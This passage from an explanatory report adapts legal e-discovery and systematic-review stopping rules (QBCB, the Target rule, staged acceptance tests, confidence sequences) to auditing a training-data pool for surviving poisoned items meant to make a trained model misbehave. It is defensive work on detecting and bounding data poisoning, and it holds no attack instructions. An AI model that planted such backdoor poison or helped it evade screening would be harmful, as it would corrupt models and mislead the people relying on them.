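Lawyers can run into the same bias within a single review. They often label a random sample of documents in advance, track what share of the sample's relevant documents the main review has found, and stop when that share reaches the recall goal. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, show that reviews stopped this way end too soon on average.

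Their example is a large collection in which every document is relevant and the goal is 50% recall. Suppose the sample contains ten documents, so reviewers stop when they come across the fifth. Ten random documents divide the reading order into 11 gaps, which are equal on average. The fifth document comes after five of those gaps, so average recall is only 5/11, or 45%. For a sample of n documents from a collection of N, it is

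average recall = 1/2 × n/(n + 1) × (N + 1)/N

The average shortfall is small for large samples. With a sample of 100 documents, average recall is 49.5%. But an individual review can fall short by much more than the average, and with a sample of ten, about 62% of reviews would stop before reaching 50% recall.

Lewis and colleagues remove the bias by choosing the stopping rule before the review starts. Imagine that reviewers read the whole collection and number the relevant documents in the order they find them. Recall reaches 80% at the same place in that order, called the 80% quantile, whichever documents are in the sample. The team decides in advance which find from the sample (the eighth, say, or the ninth) will probably come at or after that place, and stops the review there. Because the team doesn't repeatedly compare recall estimates with the goal, it can't stop at an estimate that is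 too high by chance.

The simpler of their two rules, QPET (Quantile Point Estimate Threshold), uses an estimate of the quantile. For r relevant documents in the sample and a recall goal of t, the team calculates

h = (r − 1) × t + 1

and stops at find number h, rounding up if necessary. With ten documents and a goal of 80%, h is 8.2, so they stop at the ninth find instead of the eighth. If the collection contains many relevant documents, this raises average recall from 73% to 82%. It offers no guarantee for a particular review, though, and about 38% of reviews would still fall short of 80%.

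### A stopping point with a guarantee

The stronger rule, QBCB (Quantile Binomial Confidence Bound), adds a confidence level. The team stops at find number j, where j is the smallest whole number for which

Σ C(r, k) × t^k × (1 − t)^(r − k) ≥ 1 − α, summing over k from 0 to j − 1

The left side is the chance that fewer than j of the r sample documents come before the point where recall reaches t. If that chance is at least 95%, a team that waits until it finds the jth sample document can be 95% confident that recall has reached t. The table shows the results for 80% recall.

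| Relevant documents in the sample | Finds needed before stopping | 95% upper limit on recall at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 22 | 21 | 99.8% |
| 30 | 28 | 98.8% |
| 50 | 45 | 96.0% |
| 158 | 135 | 89.8% |
| 457 | 380 | 86.0% |

Finding every relevant document is not enough if there are fewer than 14. With exactly 14, reviewers must find them all, and with a sample of 30, they can miss two.

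Cormack and Grossman had already proposed a rule of this kind, the Target rule. The team picks ten relevant documents at random, keeps them secret from the people searching, and ends the search once they have found all ten. Cormack and Grossman prove that this gives at least 70% recall with 95% reliability. A search can stop below 70% only if all ten documents are among the first 70% of relevant documents found, which happens less than 3% of the time. Lewis and colleagues show that the Target rule is a special case of QBCB and is slightly stricter than it needs to be, because nine documents are enough for 70% recall at that reliability and ten give about 74%.

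The Target rule needs the fewest labelled documents but can require a lot of extra reading. The last few relevant documents are usually far apart in the reading order, so a team that must find every sample document may have to read nearly everything. One labelling mistake in the sample can have the same effect.

Lewis and colleagues measured this review effort on about 160,000 news articles, using nine subject categories and 100 random samples of each size. In one category, the longest review with a sample of 14 relevant documents took 14 times as many readings as the longest with 30. In another, where 3% of articles were relevant, the longest review with 14 took 152,324 readings, almost the whole collection. The worst case was smallest with a sample of 129, even after including the readings needed to find those 129 documents.

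The exception was a category of articles about Algeria, where the smallest sample took the least work overall. Only 0.24% of the collection was relevant, so finding each relevant document for the sample meant reading about 410 irrelevant ones. The classifier also found every relevant article within 6,400 documents, which limited the extra reading caused by overshooting. Poison is far rarer than these articles, so a curator can't assume that a larger sample would save work overall.

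### Accept-on-zero and a test in stages

Many legal teams combine a rule of thumb with an accept-on-zero test. They search until they seem to have found nearly all the relevant documents, then sample the unread ones. If the sample contains a relevant document, they use it to retrain the classifier, search more and test again. Lewis and colleagues point out that repeating the test this way introduces sequential bias, because the team is most likely to stop on a lucky sample.

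The attraction is that each test is cheap. Dimm, in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, compares it with the direct method of estimating recall, which takes about 400 divided by the prevalence in reviews. For an accept-on-zero test that approves a search with recall below 70% at most 2.5% of the time, the number of reviews is roughly

−ln(0.025) / (prevalence × (1 − 0.70)) ≈ 12 / prevalence

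If 1% of documents are relevant, that is about 1,200 reviews instead of 40,000.

Good searches usually fail the test too. By Dimm's formula, a search with 80% recall passes only about 9% of the time, and one with 90% recall passes 29%. A search is more likely to pass than fail only if its recall is above 94%. A team that knows its search was good will be tempted to treat a failure as bad luck and try again. Calling a single borderline document irrelevant can also turn a failure into a pass.

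Dimm proposes a test in stages instead. Reviewers sample the whole collection, so any change in their idea of relevance affects found and missed documents alike. They stop early if the result is clear and enlarge the sample if it isn't. The table gives the limits for a test intended to tell whether a search's recall is above or below 75%.

| Relevant documents in the sample so far | Reject if the search had found | Accept if the search had found |
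|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14 or fewer | 24 or more |
| 50 | 32 or fewer | 43 or more |
| 100 | 69 or fewer | 82 or more |
| 200 | 145 or fewer | 156 or more |
| 400 | 300 or fewer | 301 or more |

Dimm calculated the limits for all five stages together, so that a search with recall below 70% has at most a 2.5% chance of acceptance over the whole test, and one with recall above 80% has at most a 2.5% chance of rejection. Better searches take fewer relevant documents to test, an average of 50 if recall is 90% compared with 272 if it is 75%.

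A curator can apply the same idea directly to surviving items. For example, to show that less than 1% of the surviving pool is poisoned, the curator reads 350 random items and approves the screen if all are clean. If exactly one is poisoned, the curator reads 164 more and approves if those are clean. A pool that is 1% poisoned passes this test just under 5% of the time. A pool that is only 0.1% poisoned passes 91% of the time, compared with 74% for an accept-on-zero test of 299 items, and the curator reads about 390 items on average.

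This plan accounts for a second look at the same corpus. Repairing the screen after a rejection and starting again would need a further correction.

### Checking the bound after every review

Researchers who screen medical literature also want to stop reading as soon as they safely can. In a method from Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, reviewers first read the documents that a classifier ranks highest and then switch to random draws from those that remain. After each draw, they work out the smallest number of relevant documents that would have to remain for recall to be below target:

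K = ρ_seen / τ − ρ_AL + 1, rounded down

Here τ is the target recall, ρ_AL is the number of relevant documents found before random sampling began, and ρ_seen is the number found so far, including those found in the random draws. The reviewers use the hypergeometric formula to calculate the chance of finding so few relevant documents in the random draws if K had remained. They stop if this chance is below 5%.

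The amount of reading depends heavily on how many documents K allows. In one collection, reviewers had found 45 of 47 relevant documents, and 5,029 documents remained. To confirm 95% recall, they had to rule out that three or more of the remaining documents were relevant, which would take about 3,200 random reviews that turned up no relevant documents. In another collection, they had to rule out 13 or more among 3,369, which would take only about 700 such reviews.

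Callaghan and Müller-Hansen ran the method 100 times on each of 21 collections, with a target of 95% recall. It missed the target in 3.29% of runs and saved an average of 15% of the reading. A variant that treats the most recently ranked documents as if they were a random sample missed in 0.95% of runs and saved 17%. Stopping after 50 irrelevant documents in a row saved 41% of the reading but missed the target in 39% of runs.

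Callaghan and Müller-Hansen acknowledge that they did not formally correct for testing after every document. They argue that their results show this matters little in practice, and in separate simulations the error rate stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 5%. The 3.29% is less reassuring because it includes runs where reviewers had already reached the target before random sampling began and so couldn't stop too early. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2024) later proposed a tougher standard, under which a rule with 95% confidence should ideally stop too early in at most 5% of trials for every combination of dataset, model and recall target, not just on average.

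*Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 published reviews that excluded some studies automatically and found that 57 of them gave no stopping criterion.

The problem is larger if a curator checks the ordinary bound after every item. Suppose 1% of the passed pool is poisoned, and the curator keeps reading random items until the 95% upper bound drops below 1%. This can happen after 299 reviews if none of the items is poisoned, after 473 if one is, or after 628 if two are. The chance of having wrongly approved the pool is 5% by the first of these points, 7.6% by the second and 9.3% by the third, and it continues to grow for as long as the curator keeps reviewing.

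A confidence sequence solves this problem. In *Time-Uniform, Nonparametric, Nonasymptotic Confidence Sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues define it as a series of confidence intervals that are all valid at once, however long sampling continues. At the 95% level, there is at least a 95% chance that every interval in the series contains the true value, so the curator can check the results at any time and stop for any reason without invalidating the bound. Lewis, Gray and Noel (2023) applied the idea to document review in *Confidence Sequences for Evaluating One-Phase Technology-Assisted Review*.

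The curator can build such a sequence by keeping a running score for each level of poison they want to rule out. For a level of 1%, the score is the probability of the results so far under an alternative chosen in advance, divided by their probability if 1% of the pool is poisoned. If the true level is 1%, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however many examples the curator reads. The curator can therefore rule out 1% once the score reaches 20.

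If the alternative is that the pool contains no poison, each clean item multiplies the score by 1/0.99, and the score passes 20 after 299 clean items, the same number as in an ordinary test. Checking continuously therefore requires no extra items if every item is clean. But a single poisoned item reduces the score to zero permanently, because a poisoned item is impossible under the alternative.

A more forgiving alternative gives half its weight to a pool with no poison and spreads the rest evenly over all possible levels. After 300 clean reviews, the upper bound is about 12,000 surviving poisoned items, compared with 9,735 for an ordinary test. If one of the 300 is poisoned, the bound is about 38,000, compared with 15,400 for a sample whose size the curator fixed in advance. Allowing the curator to stop at any time can therefore raise the bound substantially once reviewers find poison.

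### Stopping on cost or on a stable conclusion

Two papers from 2026 question whether recall is the right thing to aim for. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, suggest that reviewers should read another document only if

chance that it provides decisive evidence × value of knowing the truth > cost of reading it

Fletcher and Stevenson tested their rules on searches for earlier inventions that would invalidate a patent, where one relevant document settles the matter. Their rules required reading an average of 3 to 19 documents, compared with 2,148 under QBCB, but led to the wrong decision in 5% to 17% of cases, while QBCB led to none. The comparison depends on the costs they assumed. They set the cost of reading one document at a thousandth of the combined stakes, so reading 2,148 documents cost more than twice the total at stake.

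This approach shows a curator how valuable the answer must be to justify random review. Suppose it is equally likely that no poisoned items survive and that 100 do. The next random review then has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of finding poison, so it is worthwhile only if knowing the truth is worth more than the effort of about 20,000 reviews. That may well be true for a dangerous backdoor. The calculation would hardly change after 300 clean reviews, because they would barely lower the probability of poison. This approach might therefore justify a very large audit or none at all, but it gives no reason to stop at 300 reviews.

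Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, propose stopping a review when its conclusion looks stable. They tried this on reviews that asked whether a medical test's accuracy was above or below a threshold. With the better of their two methods, reviewers stop when the 95% interval around the estimated accuracy lies entirely on one side of the threshold. Across 135 outcomes, the conclusion matched the one from all the evidence 93% of the time for one measure of accuracy and 97% for the other, although reviewers had found only 42% and 31% of the relevant studies, respectively.

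Fletcher and Stevenson describe the method as heuristic. It checks an ordinary 95% interval after every relevant study, so its error rate isn't guaranteed to be 5%. If a curator wants to conclude that less than 1% of the pool is poisoned and stops when that conclusion looks stable, they are doing the same repeated checking that raised the error to 9.3%.

Researchers have also trained software to decide when to stop reviewing, using past collections whose relevant documents are already known (Bin-Hezam and Stevenson, 2025, *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method*). A curator facing a new kind of attack has no such collections to learn from.

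### What a curator can use

Recall-based rules are impractical for poison because they need a random sample of poisoned items. QBCB needs at least 14 poisoned items for an 80% recall goal. In the running example, one item in 1,000 is poisoned before screening, so finding 14 takes about 14,000 random reviews. In the pool that passed screening, the rate is one in 10,000, so finding 14 takes about 140,000 reviews, or 7,000 hours of reading. At that rate, the Target rule would take about 100,000 reviews and the first stage of Dimm's test about 250,000.

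A curator who could review 140,000 items from the passed pool wouldn't need a recall rule, because a random sample of that size directly bounds the number of surviving poisoned items. Finding 14 poisoned items in the sample gives a 95% upper bound of about 150.

QBCB does have one practical use. Lewis and colleagues note that it can also set a cut-off in a list ranked by a classifier, and a curator can do this with planted poison. Suppose the curator plants 30 poisoned items and ranks the corpus by suspicion score. If the curator sets the cut-off just low enough to catch 28 of the 30, the screen will catch at least 80% of similar poison, with 95% confidence. Fixing the number 28 in advance avoids sequential bias, but this method doesn't bound the number of poisoned items that survive.

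When a screen is repaired and retested several times, the most practical way to keep the bound valid is to fix the maximum number of tests in advance and divide the 5% risk of error among them. Each test uses a fresh random sample, drawn after the curator has finished that round of repairs. The table shows how many items must be reviewed, with none found poisoned, to certify that less than 1% of the passed pool is poisoned.

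| Maximum number of tests | Error allowed in each | Clean reviews per test | Reviews if all the tests are used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 299 | 299 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 368 | 736 |
| 5 | 1% | 459 | 2,295 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 528 | 5,280 |

Allowing for five tests makes the sample needed for each test about 54% larger, and this percentage is nearly the same for other tolerances. In the running example, certifying that fewer than 250 poisoned items survive takes about 11,700 clean reviews for a single test and 17,900 for each of five. Most of the extra reviewing comes from drawing a new sample for each test.

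The shares of error don't have to be equal. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari mention dividing the error among the tests according to a schedule fixed in advance. For example, the curator could allow 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous share for each one after that. The total never exceeds 5%, however many tests there are. The first test takes 368 clean reviews, the second 437, and each later one about 69 more than the last. This suits a curator who expects to pass early but can't say how many repairs the screen might need.

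A buyer can't tell from the final sample how many tests came before it. A curator who wants the result to be convincing should therefore record the planned number of tests before starting and disclose every sample, including those that failed.

If the budget is only 300 reviews, dividing it among several tests is a poor choice. Two tests of 150 reviews, with 2.5% error each, can give a bound no lower than about 23,800 surviving poisoned items. For five tests of 60, the figure is about 72,400. The curator should instead repair the screen first, using methods that take few or no reviews, and save the random sample for one test at the end. If that test finds one poisoned item, the curator can still report the bound of 15,400. The bound remains valid after the curator removes that item and any others like it, because removing items can't increase the number of poisoned ones that survive.

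## One corpus and 300 reviews under each approach

The approaches are easier to compare when the right answer is known. Suppose that 1,000 poisoned items survive among the 980,000 in the passed pool, ten times as many as in the earlier table, and that the curator does not know this. Nobody has run this comparison as an experiment. The percentages below come from applying the formulas already given to invented numbers.

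The poison could be in the pool in three ways:

- **Scattered:** each poisoned item comes from a different, otherwise honest source, and reviewers recognise any they read.
- **Concentrated:** all 1,000 come from three of the pool's 5,000 sources, which supplied nothing else. Reviewers recognise any they read.
- **Invisible:** the same three sources supplied all 1,000, but no reviewer can tell them from clean items.

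### What each approach would find

The table gives the chance of finding at least one poisoned item, or one bad source, and what the curator would report after finding nothing.

| Approach | Scattered | Concentrated | Invisible | Report if nothing turns up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 random passed items | 26% | 26% | 0% | At most 9,700 survive |
| Blind review of 280 passed and 20 flagged items | 25% | 25% | 0% | At most 10,400 survive |
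| 200 of the most suspicious 1%, 100 of the rest | 10% to 99% | 10% to 99% | 0% | At most 35,300 survive |
| Spot check of 50 random items | 5% | 5% | 0% | "No problems found" |
| Investigation of 300 random sources | 0% | 17% | 17% | At most 48 sources are bad |

Random review is equally likely to find poison whether it is scattered or concentrated, but a find helps more when the poison is concentrated. A curator who traces one poisoned item to its source can then remove about 333 at once. When the poison is scattered, the curator can remove only the item found, unless it contains a phrase or pattern that leads to others.

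The chance of finding poison by reviewing suspicious items depends on how informative the screen's scores are. If the 9,800 most suspicious items include 200 of the 1,000 poisoned items that survived screening, reviewing 200 of those 9,800 finds poison about 98% of the time. If the scores are uninformative, the same 200 reviews find poison about 18% of the time, no better than random reviews. The other 100 reviews raise these figures to 99% and 26%. If the attacker has kept all the poison out of the suspicious group, only those other 100 reviews can find it, and they succeed 10% of the time.

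The 5% chance for a spot check applies only if the curator drew the 50 items at random. If the curator picked them by hand, the chance could be anywhere from zero to nearly 100%, depending on whether the curator had a good lead.

Investigating sources finds nothing in the scattered case, because the sources are honest and only one item in each is bad. It works equally well in the other two cases, because investigators don't rely on the text. If they recognise only half of the bad sources they examine, the 17% falls to about 9%.

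These comparisons are based on the number of reviews, not the hours they take. If investigating a source takes an hour, the 15 hours needed for 300 readings would be enough to investigate only 15 sources, with less than a 1% chance of reaching one of the three bad ones. Reading is a much better use of time when reviewers can recognise the poison.

A curator with more time could combine the two by drawing 300 items at random, reading each one and investigating its source. This has a 26% chance of success in every case, though in the scattered case only the reading helps. It works better than drawing sources at random because large sources are more likely to come up. An attacker who mixed in clean items to hide the poison would therefore make the sources easier to find. If the three sources had also supplied 2,000 clean items, the chance of reaching at least one of them would be 60%.

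### Whether the curator's report would be true

In the scattered and concentrated cases, every upper bound in the table on surviving items is true, because even the lowest, 9,700, is far above 1,000. Finding poison would only raise the bound.

A weighted estimate would usually be far too low. If 200 of the survivors are in the suspicious group, reviewers who read 200 items there will find about four. If they find no poison in the other 100 items they review, the estimate will be about 200 survivors, a fifth of the true number. The upper bound from the same reviews is about 35,600, which is true but not very informative.

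"No problems found" is true of the 50 items in the spot check, but a buyer who took it to mean that the corpus is clean would be wrong.

The limit of 48 bad sources is correct in the concentrated and invisible cases, where there are three. In the scattered case, it is correct only if "bad" means controlled by the attacker. No sources meet that definition, so the limit has no bearing on the 1,000 poisoned items. If "bad" includes any source that supplied poison, there are 1,000 bad sources and the limit is false. The curator has to define "bad" before investigating anything.

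In the invisible case, the curator who reads 300 random items still reports at most 9,700 survivors. This is correct only by luck, because the curator would have reported the same limit if 100,000 invisible items had survived. Blind review, better scores and larger samples don't help, because a person reading a poisoned item would still judge it clean.

### Splitting the budget

A curator who wants both a bound and a good chance of finding poisoned data can divide the 300 reviews between random and targeted selection. *An Environmental Sampling Model for Combining Judgment and Randomly Placed Samples* (Sego, Bennett and colleagues, 2007) describes a formal method for doing this in buildings that might contain anthrax. Experts choose some spots to swab because contamination seems likely there, and software chooses others at random. If every swab is clean, a Bayesian calculation combines the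 results into one statement about the room.

Their example is a small office divided into 3,568 squares. The investigators want a 95% probability that at least 99% of the squares are clean. Before swabbing 25 high-risk squares, they believe there is a 70% chance that all 25 will be clean. The number of random swabs they then need depends on how much more likely they think contamination is in a high-risk square than elsewhere.

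| Assumed risk in the chosen squares compared with the rest | Random swabs needed |
|---|---|
| The same | 205 |
| 3 times | 50 |
| 5 times | 0 |

The 95% probability depends heavily on the assumption that the chosen squares carry three times the risk of the others. To reach 95%, the investigators need, to a close approximation, the equivalent of 300 clean random swabs. Under the assumption, each of the 25 chosen swabs counts as three random ones, so together they contribute 75. The prior belief contributes another 175, and the 50 random swabs supply only a sixth of the total. If the chosen squares are in fact no riskier than the others, the same clean results support a probability of only about 74%.

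Sego and colleagues recommend erring on the side of a low risk ratio. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which offers a later version of the method in its software, suggests a ratio between 1.5 and 5. The laboratory also lists the method's assumptions, which are that investigators swab every high-risk square, that the swabs never miss contamination, and that clean results in the high-risk squares make it more likely that the other squares are clean too.

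That last assumption is reasonable for spores, which drift from a source, but a poisoner who knows roughly how the screen works can make it false by writing poison that looks ordinary. The method also requires checking every suspicious item, and 200 reviews cover only a small part of the 9,800. It is safer to count only the random reviews toward the bound and to use the directed ones only to look for poison.

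The next table shows the trade-offs in splitting the 300 reviews between directed and random ones. The directed reviews come from the most suspicious 1% of the pool, and the random ones from the whole pool. The last two columns give the chance of finding at least one of the 1,000 survivors when reviewers can recognise them.

| Random reviews | Directed reviews | Bound if the random reviews are clean | Chance of a find if 200 survivors are in the suspicious group | Chance of a find if none are |
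|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 9,700 | 26% | 26% |
| 250 | 50 | 11,700 | 72% | 23% |
| 200 | 100 | 14,600 | 90% | 18% |
| 150 | 150 | 19,400 | 96% | 14% |
| 100 | 200 | 28,900 | 99% | 10% |

The first 100 directed reviews raise the bound by half, from 9,700 to 14,600, and more than triple the chance of finding poison if the scores are informative. Neither bound is close to a tolerance of 50 or 250, so the curator loses little in practice by accepting the higher one. The next 100 directed reviews double the bound and add only nine percentage points to the chance of a find. Using between 50 and 100 directed reviews seems sensible, unless the curator has reason to think an attacker has studied the screen.

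As with spot checks, the hunt should come first and the random sample last, once the curator has frozen the pool.

The patent lawsuit *Deal Genius v. O2COOL* shows how the two kinds of search can appear to conflict. In *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute Re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, Favro, the special master, describes an elusion test in which Deal Genius read 2,397 random documents from the 590,706 its search had discarded. Two were relevant. O2COOL then proposed a new search term based on two people's names, which retrieved 28 more documents, all relevant and none in the random sample. Favro thought this raised questions about the reliability of the elusion test and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of another search.

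The order to keep searching was reasonable, but the 28 documents are not evidence that the sample was faulty. A random sample of 2,397 documents would miss all 28 about 89% of the time. The two relevant documents found in the sample suggest that about 500 remained, with an exact 95% upper bound of about 1,550. The sample had therefore already shown that many probably remained, although it couldn't show where they were. The directed search found some of them, but its results can't be used to estimate how many were left.

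### A statement the curator could defend

The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023), a draft agreement that parties to a lawsuit can adapt, is a precedent for what to disclose. To justify excluding documents by keyword, a party samples 400 of the documents it would keep and 6,000 of those it would exclude, and mixes them so that reviewers can't tell which are which. It then discloses the size of each set, the size of each sample and the number of relevant documents in each sample, so that anyone can recompute the result. It also discloses copies of those relevant documents unless they are legally privileged.

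Under the protocol, reviewers also identify what kind of document the search missed. If just one excluded document is important and unavailable elsewhere, the keywords need changing, even if the totals look good. A curator should likewise describe every poisoned item found, because a single working trigger phrase is evidence of an attack.

A curator screening for poison also has to disclose how well the reviewers recognise it. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory makes the same point about buildings, where confidence after a run of clean swabs depends on how often a swab misses contamination.

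Suppose the curator spends 80 reviews on suspicious items, 200 on random ones and 20 on known poison, and reviewers flag only the known poison. The curator could then write:

The passed pool contained 980,000 items when we froze it. An item is poisoned if someone planted or altered it to make a trained model behave wrongly. Before the freeze, reviewers read 80 items drawn from the 9,800 that our screen scored as most suspicious, and found no poison. After the freeze, we used a random number generator to draw 200 items from the whole pool with equal probability. We had already fixed the sample size, the confidence level and the method of calculation, and had committed to a single test. Reviewers read the 200 items mixed with 20 known poisoned items from four published attacks, without knowing which were which. They recognised all 20 and flagged none of the others. With 95% confidence, at most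 21,600 poisoned items remain in the pool, provided that reviewers recognise them at least as reliably as the known ones. We can give no limit for poison that reviewers cannot recognise.

The bound of 21,600 poisoned items, or 2.2% of the pool, is higher than the 14,600 in the table because it allows for error in the test of the reviewers as well as in the random sample. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari state their own example as a percentage of the corpus, but a count is better here because 2.2% makes 21,600 poisoned items sound like a small number. They also point out that anyone can compare such a bound with any number of targets, including ones chosen afterward, without weakening it. A buyer can therefore apply a tolerance that the curator never considered.

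This statement would be true in the scattered and concentrated cases. It would also be true in the invisible case, because it covers only poison that reviewers can recognise.

Compare it with a typical spot-check statement:

> Our team manually reviewed a sample of the data and found no evidence of poisoning.

A buyer can conclude from this only that someone looked at some items and thought they were clean. It gives no sample size, selection method or measure of the reviewers' skill, so the buyer can't put an upper limit on the number of poisoned items below the size of the whole pool. Calling the sample "statistically significant" would add nothing, and Grossman and Cormack list that phrase among the signs of misleading statistics. They also note that a "margin of error of ±5% at a 95% confidence level" usually means a random sample of 385. In this pool, 5% would be 49,000 items. If all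 385 were clean, the exact upper bound on poisoned items would be about 7,600, so reporting the count would be more informative than the stock phrase.

The two statements should also change a buyer's estimate of the risk by different amounts. Suppose a buyer thinks it equally likely that no poison survives and that 1,000 recognisable items do. Even if the spot check covered 50 random items and the reviewers were perfect, a clean result lowers the probability of poison only from 50% to 49%. The reviews behind the longer statement lower it to about 43% if the suspicion scores are uninformative, and to about 13% if the scores put 200 of the 1,000 items in the suspicious group. If the buyer is worried about poison that no reader can recognise, neither statement should change the probability from 50%.
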